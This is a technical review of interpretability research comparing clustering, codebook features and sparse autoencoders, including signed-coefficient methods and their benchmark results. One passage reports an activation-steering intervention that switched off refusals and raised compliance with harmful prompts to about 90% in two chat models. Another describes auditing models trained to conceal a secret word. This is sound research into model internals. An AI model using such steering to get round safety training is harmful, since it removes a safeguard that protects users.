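Even the largest dictionary required far fewer activation vectors than the 4 billion used for a comparable Gemma Scope autoencoder. On a benchmark for detecting named concepts, Exemplar Partitioning did better than one way of using such an autoencoder and worse than another.

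The basic output is the number of the nearest region, which is a one-sparse code with a fixed coefficient. With 203 regions, this carries at most 7.7 bits per token. To reconstruct activations, Rumbelow let the coefficient vary and multiplied the region's direction by the activation vector's projection onto it. This code explained 50% of the variance with the exemplars as directions, and 53% with the mean direction of each region. This is a lot for a single direction per token, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained.

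### Networks that learn to use discrete codes

The clustering methods so far describe a network without changing it. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) instead retrains networks so that their layers can output only sums of a few fixed vectors, called codes. At each chosen point, the method compares the activation vector with every code in a codebook, picks the k codes with the highest cosine similarity, and passes on their sum. This is clustering when k = 1. When k is larger, it is a form of sparse coding without variable strengths, because every chosen code has a coefficient of 1. The method scores each code separately, so it may pick two similar codes even when the sum of a different pair would be closer to the activation vector.

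The network and the codes train together. One part of the loss is the ordinary next-token prediction error, and the other keeps the codes close to the activation vectors they replace. Performance was much worse in preliminary experiments that trained only the codes and left the network unchanged. The codes therefore describe a network that has adapted to them and may differ from the original.

Tamkin and colleagues first used an artificial task with known features. A machine with 100 numbered states moves at random from each state to one of ten others, and a four-layer transformer learns to predict the sequence of states, one digit at a time. In a version with k = 1, the last three feed-forward layers had codes for individual states and for the 686 combinations of a state and the next digit, although each layer has only 128 units. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%,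 compared with 70.5% for the best single units. When they replaced one state's code with another's in these layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state.

This result shows that clusters can separate features that share units. But the machine is always in exactly one state, so the task suits a partition unusually well. Even here, one code at a time was costly when the codebooks covered both the attention and feed-forward layers:

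| Codebooks in Tamkin and colleagues | Codes used at once | Codes available | Valid state transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

On English Wikipedia articles, a 410-million-parameter model had a prediction loss of 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with eight codes per attention head. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks had a loss of 2.72, so using eight codes per head raised the loss about as much as making the model less than half the size. With 64 codes per head, the larger model's loss fell to 2.55. One possible explanation is that several features are active at once and each needs a code, but the improvement alone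 doesn't prove this, because more codes also let through more information of any kind.

### The problem of combinations

Suppose the activation vector for a colour word encodes one of ten colours, one of four languages and one of five grammatical roles. A dictionary whose vectors can be added needs 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 vectors, three of which are active on each word. A partition needs 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 regions to separate every combination. If the activation vector also encodes whether the word is formal or informal, the dictionary grows to 21 vectors and the partition to 400 regions.

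The partition also splits "French" across 50 of its 200 regions, one for each combination of colour and role, so no single region represents it. If 10,000 activation vectors were divided evenly among the regions, a dictionary vector for French could be learned from 2,500 examples, while each region would have only 50. Clustering can't create a region for a combination that never occurred in the data, but a sum of dictionary vectors can represent it.

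A partition with fewer regions leaves out some of the features. To see which, suppose the directions of all 19 features are at right angles, with length 3 for colours, 2 for languages and 1 for roles, and every combination is equally common. The variances are then 8.1 for colour, 3 for language and 0.8 for role. Ten regions that sort the words by colour explain 68% of the variance. Forty regions for colour and language explain 93%, and all 200 are needed to explain the rest. Sorting by language alone would use four regions and explain only 25%, so minimising squared error gives little reason to sort the words that way.

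Rumbelow gives an example of the same limit, in which Exemplar Partitioning "never recovers the colour, language and grammar features alone". Coarse regions group activation vectors that share their heaviest feature, and finer regions split these groups by progressively lighter features, so the dictionary grows multiplicatively. A feature that is always light gets its own regions only after the method has separated all the heavier features.

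A small test on Gemma-2-2B shows this. The prompts had the form "40 (blue) red", with a number, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour. There were three colours, and each of the six ordered pairs had 50 prompts. At a coarse resolution, the method found three regions, which matched the final colours exactly. At a finer resolution, it found six regions for the colour pairs. It never produced a region for "blue in the background". In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse partition had regions for red and blue but none for yellow, and the finer one had separate regions for yellow with red and yellow with blue.

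The three-region version kept some information about the background colour, because the second-nearest exemplar was always the one for that colour. The distances to all exemplars can therefore reveal overlap that the nearest region alone does not show, but they do not add up to the original activation vector as the terms of a sparse code do. If features add, subtracting the centroid for "red, English, noun" from the centroid for "red, French, noun" gives the difference between French and English. Rumbelow suggests subtracting neighbouring regions for this reason, but has not tested it. The researcher would still have to work out which regions to compare.

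Combinations matter more when more features are active together. A partition naturally describes features that exclude each other, such as the final colours in this test. It also works well when features are so rare that two are seldom active together. In the earlier example of 20 independent features, each active 1% of the time, 21 regions (one for each feature and one for none) would be enough for all but the few inputs with two or more active features. With 1,000 such features, an average of ten are active per input, and only about 0.05% of inputs have fewer than two.

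### Directions or places?

The argument about combinations assumes that the network represents language, colour and role as directions that are added together. If the meaning of an activation vector instead depends on where it lies in activation space, regions may describe the activations better.

Some properties don't fit a single direction easily. Suppose a network represents temperature along a line, with "lukewarm" in the middle. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If it points towards the hot end and is active for lukewarm water, it is even more active for boiling water. A region can have a boundary on both sides, so it can contain lukewarm without boiling. Similarly, if the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction describes them all. Rumbelow cites multidimensional features and the unreliable results of steering models along a direction as signs that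 single directions can fail.

Moving in a given direction can also have different effects in different parts of activation space. If the next layer contains a unit that computes ReLU(h − 1), raising h from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the unit's output, but raising h from 1 to 1.5 does. The ReLUs in later layers divide the space into many regions, and within each one the rest of the network computes a fixed affine function. This supports the general idea of regions but not any particular clustering method, since K-means and Exemplar Partitioning place their boundaries according to where the data lie, not where the network's behaviour changes.

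One objection to regions is that they can split a concept arbitrarily. One region might combine happiness with sunshine and another might combine it with tasty food, so that neither contains happiness as a whole. But the network may really have two separate representations of happiness, in which case a single direction would reflect a human category rather than the network's own. Adding the same vector in both cases could help to decide between these views. If it makes the model treat both kinds of text as happier, a shared direction is the simpler explanation.

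Position clearly mattered in one of Rumbelow's interventions. She built regions from the activation vectors of harmful and benign prompts, and took the directions covered by the averages of the purely harmful regions. At layer 14, she moved activation vectors along these directions to the average position of the benign regions. Compliance with 32 harmful prompts, as judged by another language model, rose from 0 to 88% for Gemma-2-2B-it and to 91% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When she only removed the harmful component, which left the activation vectors at the overall mean along these directions, compliance was 0% for Gemma and 34% for Llama. At the other layers she tested, moving them to the benign average never raised compliance above 22%.

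The difference between the two interventions shows that the target position matters as well as the directions. But it can be explained without separate regions that have their own meanings. The intervention moved every activation vector to the same position along the same fixed directions, so a description in terms of directions would also work if the directions were measured from the right starting point.

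Regions are a more natural tool than directions for finding where one model has activation vectors and another does not. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For each version, she looked for regions that contained activation vectors from the trained model but none from the original model on the same text. She then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's embedding vector matched the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens. She used only regions to find the candidates, but relied on a direction to read the word from them.

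## Should a feature be allowed to take negative values?

Most sparse autoencoders can add latents to describe an activation vector but not subtract them, because ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all return coefficients of zero or more. Classical sparse coding and several recent autoencoders allow negative coefficients. The dispute is only about the sign of the coefficients, not about negative weights on units or anti-correlated features.

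### One axis or two latents

Suppose a language model represents gender along a single direction d, adding d for words such as "man" and −d for words such as "woman". An autoencoder with signed coefficients can describe both with one latent, but if its coefficients must be non-negative, it needs one latent for d and another for −d. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) call this fragmentation in *AbsTopK*. A researcher then has to notice that the two latents describe the same axis, and adjust both to move the model from one end to the other.

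Splitting a signed feature into two latents doesn't affect L0, since only one of them is active at a time. It takes extra dictionary space, but only for features that come in opposed pairs. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a share p of N features come in such pairs, a signed dictionary needs N(1 − p/2) latents instead of N. The saving is 5% when p is 10%, and it reaches 50% only if every feature has an opposite.

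The doubling also depends on sparsity. A non-negative autoencoder could cover the gender axis with one latent by moving its constant vector b to the "woman" end. The coefficient would then be 0 for "woman", 1 for neutral words and 2 for "man". But if 1% of tokens are male and 1% female, this latent is active on 99% of tokens instead of the 2% that are gendered. The second latent is needed when a neutral state between the two ends is common. If every input has one of only two values, a single non-negative latent works well, because one value can serve as the default.

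Zhu and colleagues also appeal to word analogies, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Difference-in-means, a supervised method, uses the same idea. It subtracts the average activation vector of one labelled group from that of another and uses the result as a direction. Both suggest that subtracting a direction can be as meaningful as adding it.

### What a negative coefficient might mean

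Many features have no opposite. A latent for French text should have a high coefficient on French and zero elsewhere, since English, Chinese and computer code have nothing in common except that they aren't French. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that a coefficient of zero in a TopK autoencoder clearly means the absence of a concept. A negative coefficient could mean an opposite, a different feature or just absence.

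A feature's coefficient can be negative just because the feature is absent, since the sign depends on which activation vector is treated as zero. Suppose half of the inputs contain a feature with value 1, and the autoencoder subtracts the mean from every activation vector. The coefficient is then 0.5 when the feature is present and −0.5 when it is absent. A signed latent would have the same magnitude in both cases, and a researcher might look for an opposite feature that doesn't exist. The problem is small for rare features. If only 1% of inputs contain the feature, its coefficient when absent is −0.01, which a sparse method would normally set to zero.

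A more serious objection is that, in superposition, the two features of an antipodal pair can have unrelated meanings, and later layers can still read each one separately. A signed latent combines them, so its positive and negative values can have unrelated meanings, which is the polysemanticity that sparse autoencoders are meant to remove. Absolute similarity caused the same problem for units by putting opposed ones in the same cluster.

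Activation vectors look the same whether the network has one gender axis or two unrelated features pointing in opposite directions. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to compare what the two directions mean or test how later layers use them.

Features that are not exactly opposite can also be fused, but with some reconstruction error. Wieciech and colleagues consider two equally common features that never occur together, with directions of length 1 and a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. The best single direction for both leaves a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length unexplained. This share is 0 for exact opposites, 1/4 for two features of the toy model's triangle and 1/2 for features at right angles. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours pairing directions that are nearly opposite, whether or not the pair makes sense.

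Finally, allowing negative coefficients gives more ways to decompose the same activation vector. In the earlier worked example, banning them rules out 3d₁ − d₃ but still leaves infinitely many exact decompositions.

### Parts, and patterns of units

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in the dictionary too, so the terms in a reconstruction can't cancel. If unit 3 has zero activation on some input, an exact reconstruction of that input can't use any dictionary vector with a weight on unit 3. Each vector therefore tends to put weight on units that are active together, which is why people describe NMF features as parts. Lee and Seung made the method famous in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces, where it found vectors that looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face.

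In most current language models, the units of the feed-forward layers (MLPs) can have negative values, so Shafran and others (2025) decomposed their activations with semi-NMF instead. A feature can then raise one unit while lowering another. The coefficients must still be non-negative, so the method can only add a feature, not subtract it.

For example, in a layer with two units, NMF can build the activation vector (2, 0) only from multiples of (1, 0). Semi-NMF can also write it as (1, 1) + (1, −1), where the two weights on unit 2 cancel. A semi-NMF feature can therefore have a nonzero weight on an inactive unit, so these features are not strictly parts of the activation. The coefficients are still simple to interpret, since zero means a feature is not used and a larger value means it is used more.

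| Method | Coefficients | Weights on units | Vectors for an axis with a neutral middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | zero or positive | zero or positive | two, neither with negative weights |
| Semi-NMF | zero or positive | either sign | two, pointing opposite ways |
| ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders | zero or positive | either sign | two, pointing opposite ways |
| Signed autoencoders | either sign | either sign | one |

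Standard sparse autoencoders have the same sign constraints as semi-NMF, but they also use an encoder and enforce sparsity.

### Deriving AbsTopK from sparse coding

Zhu and colleagues show that the common activation functions follow from sparse coding with different penalties. For a fixed dictionary, they write the sparse coding objective with a general penalty R on the coefficients:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - b - \textstyle\sum_i c_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda R(c)$$

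The proximal gradient method minimises this by repeating two steps. It first moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared error, which gives a provisional list u. It then replaces u with a nearby list that has a low penalty:

$$\mathrm{prox}(u) = \arg\min_c \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c - u \rVert^2 + \lambda R(c)$$

If the coefficients start at zero and the step size is 1, the first step gives uᵢ = dᵢ·(x − b). Replacing dᵢ with a learned encoder vector eᵢ, and −dᵢ·b with a learned constant aᵢ, gives uᵢ = eᵢ·x + aᵢ, which is how a sparse autoencoder computes its encoder values. The second step is then the activation function.

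| Penalty or limit | Negative coefficients | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of absolute coefficients | forbidden | uᵢ − λ if positive, otherwise 0 | ReLU with a shift |
| number of non-zero coefficients | forbidden | uᵢ if at least √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
| at most k non-zero coefficients | forbidden | the k largest values, with any negative ones set to 0 | TopK |
| at most k non-zero coefficients | allowed | the k values furthest from 0, with their signs | AbsTopK |

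(The JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) rather than the √λ given earlier because the squared error is halved here.)

The last two rows differ only in whether coefficients can be negative. Setting a coefficient to zero adds uᵢ²/2 to the distance from u, and keeping it adds nothing. If only k coefficients can be kept, the best choice is the k with the largest squares, whatever their sign. If negative coefficients are forbidden, a negative uᵢ becomes zero even if it is selected, so selecting it has no benefit.

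If the encoder values are (3, −4, 1) and k = 1, TopK returns (3, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, −4, 0). Half the squared distance from the original values is 8.5 for TopK and 5 for AbsTopK. Whether AbsTopK's output is better depends on what the second latent represents. On a gender axis, −4 is strong evidence for "woman", which TopK discards. But if the latent represents French, −4 may only reflect interference from other features, in which case it should be set to zero, as TopK does.

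The derivation explains the encoder's form better than its accuracy. The usual guarantee for the proximal gradient method requires a small step, at most 1/16 when the dictionary has 16 times as many vectors of length 1 as there are units. A single step of size 1 would overshoot, so training has to find encoder vectors that compensate.

An AbsTopK autoencoder with m latents is exactly equivalent to a TopK autoencoder with 2m latents in which each latent is paired with a copy that has all signs reversed. The best TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents is therefore at least as accurate as the best AbsTopK autoencoder. At equal size, neither can always reproduce what the other does, and only experiments can show which reconstructs better.

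### The AbsTopK experiments

Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK autoencoders on two middle layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the layer had units, and the largest k was about a tenth of the number of units, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen. They trained each autoencoder for 30,000 steps with batches of 4,096. In their plots, AbsTopK has lower reconstruction error than the other two for most sparsity levels and models.

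As an illustration, they give a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in pairs of sentences that are otherwise identical.

They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, on eight combinations of model and layer. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven, although the paper claims that it won them all. Its advantage was most consistent in removing spurious correlations, where it won all eight comparisons. In this test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researcher then switches off latents related to gender and checks whether the classifier does better on balanced data. On layer 18 of Qwen, for example, AbsTopK scored 0.35, against 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

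Another experiment steered the models towards safer answers. It measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and layer in Zhu and colleagues | Test | No steering | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
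| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on every line of the table. Compared with difference-in-means, it was slightly less safe in three of the four cases and kept slightly more general ability in three. Many of these gaps are around one point, and the table has no error bars, so the comparison with difference-in-means is best read as a draw. That is still notable because difference-in-means, unlike the autoencoder, needs labelled examples.

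### A threshold on each side

AbsTopK always uses k latents, even when most of the candidates are weak. Wieciech and colleagues instead give each latent a dead zone around zero. Their starting point is the Gated autoencoder, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, so that the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink active coefficients. Let tᵢ = dᵢ·(x − b) be the projection of the activation vector onto the dictionary vector. In the simplest version, which the paper recommends, the coefficient is

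$$c_i = \begin{cases} g_i t_i + h_i & \text{if } \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i > \delta_i \\ g_i t_i - h_i & \text{if } \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i < -\delta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An extra ReLU prevents a coefficient from getting the wrong sign. With αᵢ and gᵢ set to 1, βᵢ and hᵢ set to 0 and a threshold of 2, the projections 3, −4 and 1 become 3, −4 and 0. A positive βᵢ makes positive coefficients easier to produce and negative ones harder, so a latent can learn to have coefficients of practically only one sign.

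The loss penalises only how far a latent goes beyond its threshold. A further term trains the gate to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, with the dictionary held fixed. Without this term, 98% of latents died and L0 fell to about 2.

On artificial data with 128 axes, each taking positive and negative values, the signed autoencoder needed half as many latents as an ordinary Gated autoencoder to reach the same error, as theory predicts. The signed autoencoder reached an error of 0.00996 with 128 latents. The Gated autoencoder had an error of 0.01298 with 128 latents and needed 256 to reach 0.00996.

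Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed autoencoder of 16,384 latents with Gated autoencoders of the same size and twice the size, using real activations from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The figures below are for an L0 of 64, averaged over three training runs. A positive number in the first two columns means the signed autoencoder explained more variance.

| Site in Wieciech and colleagues | Explained variance, against double size | Explained variance, against same size | Share of dead latents, against double size |
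|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 | −0.735 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.349 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.543 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 | −0.820 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 | −0.622 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.413 |

The signed autoencoder appears to do the same work as a Gated autoencoder with twice as many latents. This is a weak test of whether real features come in pairs, because the Gated autoencoder never had twice as many working latents. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the Gated autoencoder's 32,768 latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600, while nearly all of the signed autoencoder's 16,384 latents were alive. Doubling the Gated autoencoder's size raised its explained variance there by only about 0.001, and lowered it on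 the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B. The experiment does show that signed latents stay alive more easily.

The method can also be unstable. On the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, the version with 32,768 latents sometimes reconstructed activations far worse than returning the mean would. These failures began when the thresholds started to train, and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented them in every run.

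### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

Wieciech and colleagues then tested whether signed latents represent axes such as male–female. They sampled 150 latents that were active in both directions and collected 12 texts for each side. Two language models judged how the two sides were related, without being told which method had produced each latent.

The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found a clear opposition in two of them, or 1.5%. Random pairings of sides from different latents gave 0%, which is not significantly lower. The judges called the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings (65%), AbsTopK latents (59%) and pairs of nearly opposite latents from the Gated autoencoder (63%). One of the few real axes had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

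The judges agreed only moderately (κ = 0.50), and both could at least partly interpret the two sides of only 36% of the latents. They did recognise all four clear-cut oppositions included as a check. The true rate of oppositions could be much higher if many are hard to name, but the man–woman latent is evidently not typical.

The result shows that signed latents usually fuse unrelated features, as critics would expect. Nearly opposite pairs of features in a non-negative dictionary are also mostly unrelated, so a non-negative autoencoder that gives each its own latent has usually not split one concept in two.

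The method also affects how two-sided the features appear. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, every AbsTopK latent was active often enough in both directions to calibrate each side, compared with only 28% of the latents in the smaller autoencoder with dead zones. This is to be expected, because AbsTopK selects large negative values whether or not they are meaningful.

An intervention gave a more favourable result. The researchers pushed a latent to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value and recorded how the probability of every possible next token changed. A score of 1 means the two changes were exact opposites. Signed latents scored 0.83 on average, and AbsTopK latents did about as well. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way damaged the model similarly. Nearly opposite pairs of Gated latents also scored negatively, from −0.38 to −0.71.

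A signed latent is thus a useful control in both directions, even when no one can name what it controls. This is consistent with the judges' verdict, because the two directions can have opposite effects on the probabilities without representing opposite topics. For example, one direction might make legal terms more likely while the other makes recipes more likely.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

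Nelson and colleagues study signed coefficients for a different reason, which is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features. When that happens, at least one of them can't be a correct account of the network. They call an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from the order of the latents and their signs. The signs don't matter because flipping the sign of both a dictionary vector and its coefficient leaves their product unchanged.

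A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable coefficients. For example, suppose a two-dimensional dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both decompositions are exact and use two latents, so an encoder could learn either. Requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't exclude either one, because all the coefficients are already positive. The requirement does help for (1, 0), where using the last two vectors would take coefficients of about 1.49 and −0.75, so that decomposition is ruled out.

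To make the coefficients unique, the latents that occur together must be distinct enough. Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For any coefficients c on a relevant set of latents, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert c \rVert^2 \le \lVert \textstyle\sum_i c_i d_i \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert c \rVert^2$$

with a small δ. In the classical version, this must hold for every possible set of a given size, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. The new version covers only the latents that are active on either of two inputs that actually occur. Under this condition, and with sufficiently varied data, the paper proves that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error must nearly agree. After the paper's acceptance, the researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean and OpenAI's language model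 GPT-6 Astra, found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak, and replaced it.

An opposed pair breaks the condition because d and −d, each with a coefficient of 1, sum to zero. The theory doesn't cover non-negative dictionaries that contain such pairs. This is a practical reason to allow negative coefficients, but it doesn't prove that non-negative autoencoders are unstable, since sparsity discourages activating both members of a pair and letting them cancel.

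The researchers built their autoencoder in three steps. They replaced TopK with AbsTopK. Then they added a penalty on overlap between latents that compete on the same input, which for dictionary vectors of length 1 is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

where S contains the 2k latents with the largest absolute encoder values. They call this version iSAE. Finally, they let the encoder revise its coefficients five times instead of computing them in one step, which gives iSAE-ME.

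All versions had 4,096 latents. The first test used artificial data with 768 dimensions and known features, half of whose coefficients were negative. AbsTopK reduced the error by 29% on the simpler data, from 0.447 to 0.318, and by 15% on a harder set with clustered directions, from 0.357 to 0.303. Both reductions are smaller than the "around 30-40%" in the paper's text. On the simpler data, the similarity between the dictionaries of two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.94 with AbsTopK and to 0.999 with iSAE-ME. The test suits signed coefficients, since a dictionary with only non-negative coefficients would need 8,192 latents to have one for each sign of each feature.

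The results were different on real activations. The experiments used layer 12 of Pythia-160M and image patches from DINOv2, a vision network, with k set to 40. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched latents from two runs. Shared latents is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

| Network | Autoencoder in Nelson and colleagues | Error | Dictionary similarity | Shared latents |
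|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

AbsTopK had a higher error than TopK on both networks, by 7% on Pythia and 8% on DINOv2. Signed coefficients allow more decompositions in principle, but on Pythia the AbsTopK dictionaries were more stable, with more latents shared between autoencoders than under TopK. On DINOv2 the difference in shared latents was negligible.

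No version was best at everything. The overlap penalty made coefficients more consistent when a separate solver (orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks dictionary vectors one at a time) computed them from the finished dictionaries. But with the autoencoder's own encoder, the penalty lowered the number of shared latents on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both networks but the least stable results on the two measures in the table. Nelson and colleagues suspect that it is hard to train, since it did very well on artificial data. The theorem is of little help here because it guarantees agreement only as the error approaches zero, and the errors were 0.15 to 0.24 on inputs of length 1.

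They also ran four SAEBench tests on the Pythia autoencoders. TopK was slightly ahead of AbsTopK in all four. On removing spurious correlations, where Zhu and colleagues had found AbsTopK's most consistent advantage, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK because latents are switched off by setting them to zero, which on a gender axis is the midpoint between male and female. But the same objection would apply to the original study, where AbsTopK scored higher.

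### Why the reconstruction results conflict

For a given dictionary and k, allowing negative coefficients can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, because every non-negative solution is still available. If AbsTopK reconstructs worse than TopK, the cause must be how the encoder chooses coefficients or which solution training reaches.

The toy model's triangle shows how a one-step encoder can mistake negative interference for a feature if it selects values by size alone. With a single active feature of value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. If k is 2, TopK keeps the 1 and sets the rest to zero, which is correct. AbsTopK also keeps one of the −½ values, so it subtracts an inactive feature and has a squared error of 0.25. In superposition, training can reduce this interference but not remove it.

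The low error of iSAE-ME fits this explanation, since an encoder that revises its coefficients can correct such mistakes. The result doesn't prove the explanation, because Nelson and colleagues did not test TopK with a five-step encoder, which might have lowered its error just as much.

But interference should have hurt AbsTopK in the original study as well. Nelson and colleagues attribute the conflict to possible differences in training, and the two set-ups do differ a good deal:

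| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest language model | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
| Latents per unit | 16 | 5.3 |
| Training vectors | about 123 million | 512 million (Pythia) |
| Encoder at the start | not described | approximate inverse of the decoder |
| Extra loss against dead latents | not described | yes |

The last row may matter most. Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders can lose most of their latents without special measures. An AbsTopK latent should die less often because it can be selected for either a large positive or a large negative value. If many of the TopK latents in the first study were dead, AbsTopK would have done better partly because more of its latents were in use, and Nelson and colleagues' extra loss would have removed that advantage. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead.

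Dictionary size is a less promising explanation. Signed coefficients save space, so they should help most where latents are scarce. But AbsTopK did worse in the second study, which had far fewer latents per unit.

A third set of results, from Wieciech and colleagues, also suggests that the sign rule matters less than the rest of the design. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance and the non-negative Gated autoencoder explained 71%, even though 74% of the Gated autoencoder's latents were dead and none of AbsTopK's were. Their own signed autoencoder explained 74% of the variance. When they kept AbsTopK's rule for choosing latents but computed the coefficients as in their own method, the variance explained rose from 67% to 72%. Both versions allow negative coefficients, so most of the gap between the two signed methods comes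 from something other than sign.

One way to separate these explanations would be to train TopK with m and with 2m latents and AbsTopK with m latents, all with the same encoder and the same protection against dead latents. AbsTopK should come close to the larger TopK autoencoder if networks mostly represent two-sided axes, and should do no better than the smaller one if most features have no opposite. None of the three studies includes this test.

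## Which does better when both are run on the same network?

Several experiments have run clustering and sparse autoencoders on the same activations, and clustering often did as well or better. But the experiments measured different things, and some of the scores were for clusters that were allowed to overlap, so a good score for clustering doesn't always mean that non-overlapping clusters did well.

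### Early comparisons on images

In 2011, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and Honglak Lee used k-means, sparse autoencoders and other methods to learn features from small image patches, then trained a classifier on the features. K-means gave the best accuracy, but only with a soft code, in which every centroid closer to the patch than average gets a positive value. When only the nearest centroid was active, k-means did worse than the sparse autoencoder.

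Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared the methods on an early layer, with 256 units, of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered the layer's activation vectors by cosine similarity and treated each centroid as a direction. For each direction, they found the five images with the highest values, used a separate image network to measure the similarity of every pair, and averaged the results. This average is their interpretability index, which has arbitrary units.

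K-means did better than the best version of a small sparse autoencoder, with a mean index of −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 (higher is better). K-means also beat PCA and NMF, and the number of clusters (128, 256 or 512) made little difference.

The autoencoder was trained on only 50,000 activation vectors, compared with billions in later work. The index also probably favours clusters, because it compares whole images. A latent for blue backgrounds could be accurate and still score badly if its top images show a boat, a bird and an aeroplane. A centroid is an average of whole activation vectors, so the images closest to it tend to be alike in most respects. The index also scores each direction separately, so the same image can be in the top five for several clusters.

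### How much can a single cluster reproduce?

An informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors, compared k-means clustering with autoencoders on explained variance. The k-means runs covered two layers and used about 4,000 or 16,000 centroids, to match the sizes of publicly available autoencoders. Representing each token's activation by one centroid explained 72–87% of the variance. Standard autoencoders explained about as much, while better ones often passed 90%.

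Clustering's apparent lead over autoencoders disappeared when both were measured with the same definition of explained variance. The first version of this result used a different definition for each method, and clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents could match. In an independent rerun on Pythia, k-means explained 60% of the variance under one definition and 72% under another.

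In a similar test on GPT-2, 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active latents. An autoencoder with four active latents did about as well as clustering. This is a little surprising, because the best possible autoencoder with one active latent is at least as accurate as k-means on the training data. Training may not have found a good enough dictionary, or the one-step encoder may have chosen the wrong latents. These were quick experiments without peer review, and the autoencoders for Pythia may have been weak.

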